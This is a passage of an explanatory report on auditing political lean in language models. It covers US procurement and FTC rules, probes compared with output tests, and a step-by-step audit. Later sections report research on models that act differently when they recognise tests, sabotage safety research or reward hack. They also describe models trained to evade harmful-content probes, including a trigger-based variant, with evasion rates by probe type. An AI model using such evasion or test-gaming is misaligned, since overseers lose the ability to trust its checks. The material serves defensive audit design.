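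The training depends on a centre, although the comparison of paired answers does not. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic, and training gave the highest reward to answers halfway between them. If the left-leaning answer was more extreme than the right-leaning one, training would have pulled the model to the left, a problem that also arises with lopsided reference texts for a probe. Phan and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-5.5, for the final scores and report that other judges ranked the models in the same order. This agreement supports the ranking, but it does not show where the centre is.

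### What the US government requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. It sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". The order's own example of such a dogma is DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion), as quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

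A neutrality rule that uses one side's programme as its example can be accused of taking sides, and it makes compliance hard to judge. For example, Tam got a response from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that described federal DEI programmes as "designed to promote diversity, equity, and inclusion". A supporter would call that a definition, but an opponent might see it as repeating the programmes' own publicity.

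The order also forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgements in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. An unintended or openly disclosed lean might therefore not break the rule.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies that December. The memo repeats the principles without mentioning DEI. New contracts must require compliance, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. A vendor that refuses to correct a problem can lose its contract. Vendors must supply basic documents, and agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as those using prompt pairs on political topics. But the memo sets no passing score, and Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors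 evaluate themselves. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, repeatedly changed the wording of a standard contract clause while drafting it. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*, the GSA proposed in March 2026 that contractors make "commercial efforts" to ensure that models followed the principles, and in June that they be required to ensure it. The final clause is weaker. It drops the ban on partisan judgements and requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", using factors it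 chooses, and can suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley.

A day later, the Pentagon instead issued contract templates for enforcing the principles, and Harper reports that its purchasing chief called compliance mandatory. The GSA's clause thus comes close to a pure accuracy standard, while the Pentagon still also asks for ideological neutrality.

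These rules cover only what the government buys. The 2025 order said the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market (quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). But a year later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed applying the law against deceptive business practices to companies that market AI systems, in its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The FTC argues that people can reasonably expect an AI system to try to be truthful and accurate (quoted in PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots*, 2026). A company that distorts answers for undisclosed ideological reasons could therefore be deceiving its customers, even if it distorts them to comply with a state law such as Colorado's AI Act.

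This standard combines accuracy with disclosure. On the FTC's reasoning, a chatbot sold openly as conservative or progressive would seem safer than one that falsely claimed to be objective. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) objects that the draft misunderstands both how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. That objection is strongest where facts and values are hard to separate, which is where most accusations of political bias arise. The FTC (2026) took comments until 31 July, and when it opened the consultation it did not say whether or when it would adopt a final version.

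### Can a model's internals be neutral?

All of these tests and rules judge what a model writes. Vought even advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model computes its activations. But Tam found that a model can write balanced text while keeping partisan structure in its internal representations, and some people may want a stricter standard that also requires removing that structure.

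That standard would make a model less able to treat both sides fairly. Suppose a model represents an argument for gun control as (1, 0.4) and an argument for gun rights as (1, −0.4), and a developer deletes the second number. Both arguments become (1, 0). If nothing else in the activations distinguishes them, every later layer processes them identically, and the model can no longer identify which side an argument supports. It could not write a good case for either side, detect that a summary had left one out, or recognise "gun grabbers" as a term only one side uses. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise, which requires information about how the sides differ.

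A more sensible internal standard would allow the knowledge and restrict its use. Suppose a model ranks job applicants, and two of them have the same qualifications but volunteered for opposite parties. The activations will probably differ, because the model has read two different applications. What matters is whether the difference affects the ranking. For a direction θ that separates the parties, the requirement is:

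ranking score at x + kθ = ranking score at x

for any k within the range that ordinary applications produce. A model could meet this requirement and still know everything about party politics. The requirement would make no sense for a request to write a Republican speech, where the model should use that knowledge.

Neutral internals are harder to define when the task is itself political. One could require the default model's reading to fall halfway between those of its own liberal and conservative answers, but this is the midpoint standard again and faces the same objections. One could instead require "liberal" and "conservative" to be equally close to "good" inside the model. Llama 3.1 8B nearly passes that test, but it came out as liberal on the truth probes of Kozlowski and colleagues. That result could reflect a lean or fidelity to the evidence, and we can't tell which from the activations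 alone.

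## When should an auditor rely on internal readings and when on behaviour?

An auditor who wants to know what a chatbot tells its users about politics should rely on its outputs. Internal readings are more useful for questions that outputs don't settle, such as whether a model that declines to take sides has a preference that its outputs don't show. For now, these readings are better for deciding what to test next than for drawing conclusions.

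### The case for outputs

One reason to study a model's behaviour is that users see only its text. More fundamentally, Aldahoul and colleagues argue that a language model may have no single hidden ideology to find. People feel pressure to keep their opinions consistent, both from their own discomfort with contradiction and from their communities. A model faces no such pressure, and its answers can differ with each role, instruction and setting. On this view, an auditor should sample the situations users are actually in instead of searching for one true position. A probe doesn't avoid the problem, because the model computes new activations for every prompt.

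Outputs are also easier to compare than activations. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with voters using the same survey questions for both. An auditor using activations would have to fit and anchor a separate measure for every model, and could not compare the models with voters, who have no activations.

Behavioural tests are easier to set up, since anyone with an account can question a chatbot, while recording activations requires the model's weights and hardware that can run them. But someone has to rate every essay the chatbot writes, whereas a probe, once built, takes very little computation to use. On Llama 3.1 8B, it adds 4,096 multiplications per token to the roughly 8 billion the model already performs.

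### The case for internal readings

Outputs are least informative when a model refuses to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro took no side on any of 92 survey questions, which left nothing to place on a scale. A model computes activations before it declines, so an auditor could still take a reading from an open model. The truth probes of Kozlowski and colleagues need only a statement as input, so the model doesn't have to answer a question.

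Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. For the UK AI Security Institute, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether four models would sabotage safety research in simulations and, separately, whether the models could tell an evaluation from real use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this awareness as one reason why testing a finished model from outside is not enough.

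Some evidence suggests that probes can detect behaviour a developer would otherwise miss. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Goodfire built probes that detect it in real time. Probes for political lean are harder to check. An auditor can compare a reward-hacking probe's readings with what the model did, but has no such record for a lean that never appears in the model's text.

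When a model recognises a test, its internal activations may change along with its answers. An auditor can check for this by asking the same question in a survey format and in the middle of a realistic conversation. If the readings change as much as the answers do between the two settings, using them does not protect the audit against a model that responds differently when tested.

Neither internal readings nor behaviour is clearly less sensitive to a question's wording, since both vary with it. Suppose a model picks "support" with probability 0.55 under one wording and 0.45 under another. An auditor who records only the likelier answer will see a complete reversal. Sampling the answer 100 times under each wording would show a small shift, as might an internal reading.

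### What each combination of results means

If a default model's outputs and the anchored readings of its activations both lean left, an auditor can report that the model favours the left in the situations the audit covered, and that its activations carry a matching signal. This agreement is weaker evidence if the two measures share a flaw. A set of statements weighted towards one subject could push both to the left, and so could using the same AI model to rate the answers and choose the reference texts. Agreement also doesn't show that the direction used for the readings causes the lean. To test that, the auditor can set the reading to its average for balanced answers and see whether the lean in the text disappears.

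Internal readings and behaviour may also show opposite political leans, as they did for the models Kim and colleagues studied. In that case the auditor should run both measures on the same texts and check the zero point of the internal readings, which is the more likely source of error.

If neither measure shows a lean, the auditor can conclude only that any lean is smaller than the audit could detect. On a scale from −1 to 1, an estimate of 0.03 with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.11 rules out a lean of 0.2 in either direction. If the interval ran from −0.25 to 0.31, a lean of 0.2 in either direction would still be possible. A good next step is to repeat the audit on a copy of the model that has been instructed to favour one side slightly without admitting it. If human raters can see this planted lean but the audit misses it, the original result is only weak evidence that the model has no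 lean.

A lean that appears only in the outputs is still a lean, and it reaches users. The probe may have missed it because the auditor chose the wrong layer or direction. The test format could also have produced the lean, as Tam suspects forced-choice questionnaires do, so the auditor should repeat the questions in open-ended form. If the lean disappears, the questionnaire probably created it. If it remains, the auditor can fit new probes to the model's own one-sided answers, but the developer has a problem to fix even if those probes fail.

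An apparent lean found only in the activations supports the weakest conclusion. For example, nearly all of Tam's readings of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell on the Republican side while the text stayed balanced. The cause could be the style of the text, knowledge of what each party believes, or a preference that training has hidden, and only the last would be a lean. The auditor should first repeat the readings with reference answers in the same style. If the readings still lean the same way, the auditor should look for situations where the lean also appears in the text, such as long conversations or tasks like ranking job applicants, where politics comes up only in passing.

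Auditors can also test how a model responds to users who reveal their politics. Tam suggests that a model could return to partisan text when it infers a user's party and amplifies it. A model with no preference could adapt equally to both sides, so adapting to users is not in itself a hidden lean. An imbalance would be more suspicious, for example if an openly conservative user moved the answers 0.2 to the right and an equally open liberal user moved them 0.5 to the left.

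### An audit step by step

Researchers have tried most of the following steps separately. An auditor could combine them on any open model.

1. Fix the concept and the neutral standard in advance. The auditor writes down the model version, the kind of lean in question, what counts as neutral and how large a lean would matter. Aldahoul and colleagues describe their own estimates as snapshots, because models change between versions. A written plan also stops the auditor from picking the most striking of many analyses. With 20 independent analyses of a neutral model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

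2. Choose the statements with experts from several sides. Each expert checks that supporters of a position would accept its wording. Half of the statements should be liberal and half conservative, so that a tendency to agree cancels out. The experts also mark factual claims with strong evidence behind them, which the auditor scores for accuracy instead of lean. Where the experts can't agree on a statement, the auditor can run the analysis with and without it.

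3. Collect open-ended answers. The prompts should resemble real questions, and the model should have the same instructions and search tools as the public product. Different wordings matter more than repeated answers. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 between wordings and 0.2 between answers to one wording. Ten wordings with five answers each give a standard error of √(0.3²/10 + 0.2²/50), or about 0.10. Doubling the answers per wording barely changes this, but doubling the wordings cuts it to 0.07. Raters from both parties score the texts, and the auditor counts refusals separately.

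4. Fit and anchor the internal measure. The same model writes liberal and conservative answers to the same prompts in its usual style, and the raters confirm that both sets are equally committed. The auditor fits a probe to some issues and tests it on others. If a probe fitted to taxes and guns can't separate the two sides on abortion, it needs a separate direction for abortion or should give no score there.

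5. Run controls for names, topic and register. Attributing one passage to a Democrat and then to a Republican should barely move the reading. For topic, the auditor shuffles the liberal and conservative labels within each topic and refits the probe, which should then do much worse. For register, the auditor rewrites each answer formally and casually. If switching sides moves the reading by 0.12 and switching style moves it by 0.09, the probe can't support a claim about a lean of 0.02.

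6. Test by steering. Nourji describes probing as diagnostic rather than causal, so the auditor also has to change the activations. The pushes should stay within the natural range of the readings, with equally strong pushes along random directions for comparison. Raters score the resulting texts without knowing which push produced them.

7. Report each issue separately, with its uncertainty. The report should also show how often the conclusion changes under other reasonable settings.

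With invented figures, part of such a report might look like this:

| Issue | Lean in outputs | Lean in activations |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | −0.05 ± 0.10 | 0.02 ± 0.15 |
| Gun control | −0.40 ± 0.10 | −0.35 ± 0.15 |
| Policing | 0.02 ± 0.10 | −0.30 ± 0.15 |

The same model has no detectable lean on taxes, leans in both measures on gun control, and leans only in its activations on policing. Averaging the two measures would be a mistake because on policing it would give −0.14, a lean that neither measure found, and hide the disagreement that gives the auditor a reason to investigate further.

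### Who can look inside closed models?

Outside auditors can't take internal readings from Claude or GPT, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the weights. Readings from an open model such as Llama are no substitute, since they describe a different model. The developers would have to take the readings themselves or give outside auditors access to the models' internals.

Until recently, most outside evaluators of AI could only send prompts to a model and study its replies. In 2026, developers began giving outside evaluators more access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements in which independent evaluators, usually working in a developer's offices, have much the same access as employees to its systems, staff and documents. Banks and nuclear plants already have on-site inspections.

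In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

None of these organisations has announced work on political lean. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. METR's work at Anthropic concerns risk, and at OpenAI it will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Charnock and colleagues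 recommend starting with the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and alignment, though they want assessments to cover more areas later.

Some of the access OpenAI offers assessors would suit a political audit. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that assessors can receive checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training, if their work requires them. An auditor could use these to find out when in training a lean appeared. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's staff, but will publish some findings. Transluce can run its own tests on a handful of models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but its published terms do not mention activations.

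Critics say the programme gives assessors too little access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. These limits would matter less for measuring political lean, because an auditor would mainly need to run a fixed set of prompts through a released model, record its activations and steer it.

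Publication could be a bigger obstacle. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in set categories, and it decides what falls within them. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

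Redactions on that scale would ruin a political audit, because neither party would have reason to trust a verdict it could not check. But the statements, reference answers and ratings in such an audit reveal little about how a company builds its models, so a developer should be able to let the auditor publish them. Repeating the measurements is harder. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, warned that reproducing a test may require a model's weights, EconoTimes reports. Until a developer agrees to such an audit, outsiders have to judge its closed models by their behaviour.

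### Training a model against a reading

If a developer trains a model until a good internal measure of its political lean reads zero, the measure could stop tracking the lean. Training rewards any change that lowers the score, including one that doesn't change what the model writes.

Gupta and Jenner (2025), in *RL-Obfuscation*, tested this danger with harmful answers instead of political ones. They fitted probes that detect harmful text in three models, then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for harmful answers that the probe failed to flag. The probe itself stayed fixed. The table gives the share of harmful answers that escaped detection after training, with the probe set to flag 1% of harmless answers by mistake:

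| Probe | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 75% | 82% | 59% |
| Linear, highest-scoring token | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| Attention-based | 1% | 2% | 2% |

The 100% should not count as a success, because Llama 2's answers in that run had collapsed to the lowest possible quality score. Apart from that run, the linear probes that averaged over tokens were easy to evade, and the other types were mostly hard to evade. This is a concern for political readings because Kim and colleagues also averaged over whole essays. An average is easy to dilute. If one token in ten has a reading of 1 and the others have a reading of 0, the average is 0.1. Adding ten more tokens with a reading of 0 halves the average to 0.05 but leaves the highest reading at 1.

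The models did learn to use certain tokens much more often. Their internal representations changed too, since their activations differed from the original model's even on identical text. Fitting a new probe afterwards is only a partial remedy. In another experiment, Gupta and Jenner trained Llama 2 to evade the probe only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A new probe fitted to answers without the trigger still missed many answers with it, though slightly fewer than the old probe did.

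Gupta and Jenner call their method a stress test because they deliberately rewarded the models for staying harmful. A developer trying to remove a political lean would not reward the lean, so evasion should be less likely. Gupta and Jenner still think their results suggest a possible risk in ordinary training that uses such probes.

Output tests can fail in a similar way if a developer trains a model on the published questions. But that training at least changes text that people read, while training on an internal reading may change only the reading. Developers are therefore safer training on outputs and using the readings only to check the result. The auditor should also keep some prompts and probes private. In Gupta and Jenner's experiments, evasion carried over to unseen probes of similar design, so the private probes should be of a different type from the public ones. If the public scores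 fall to zero and the private ones don't change, the model has learned to pass the public test without losing the lean.
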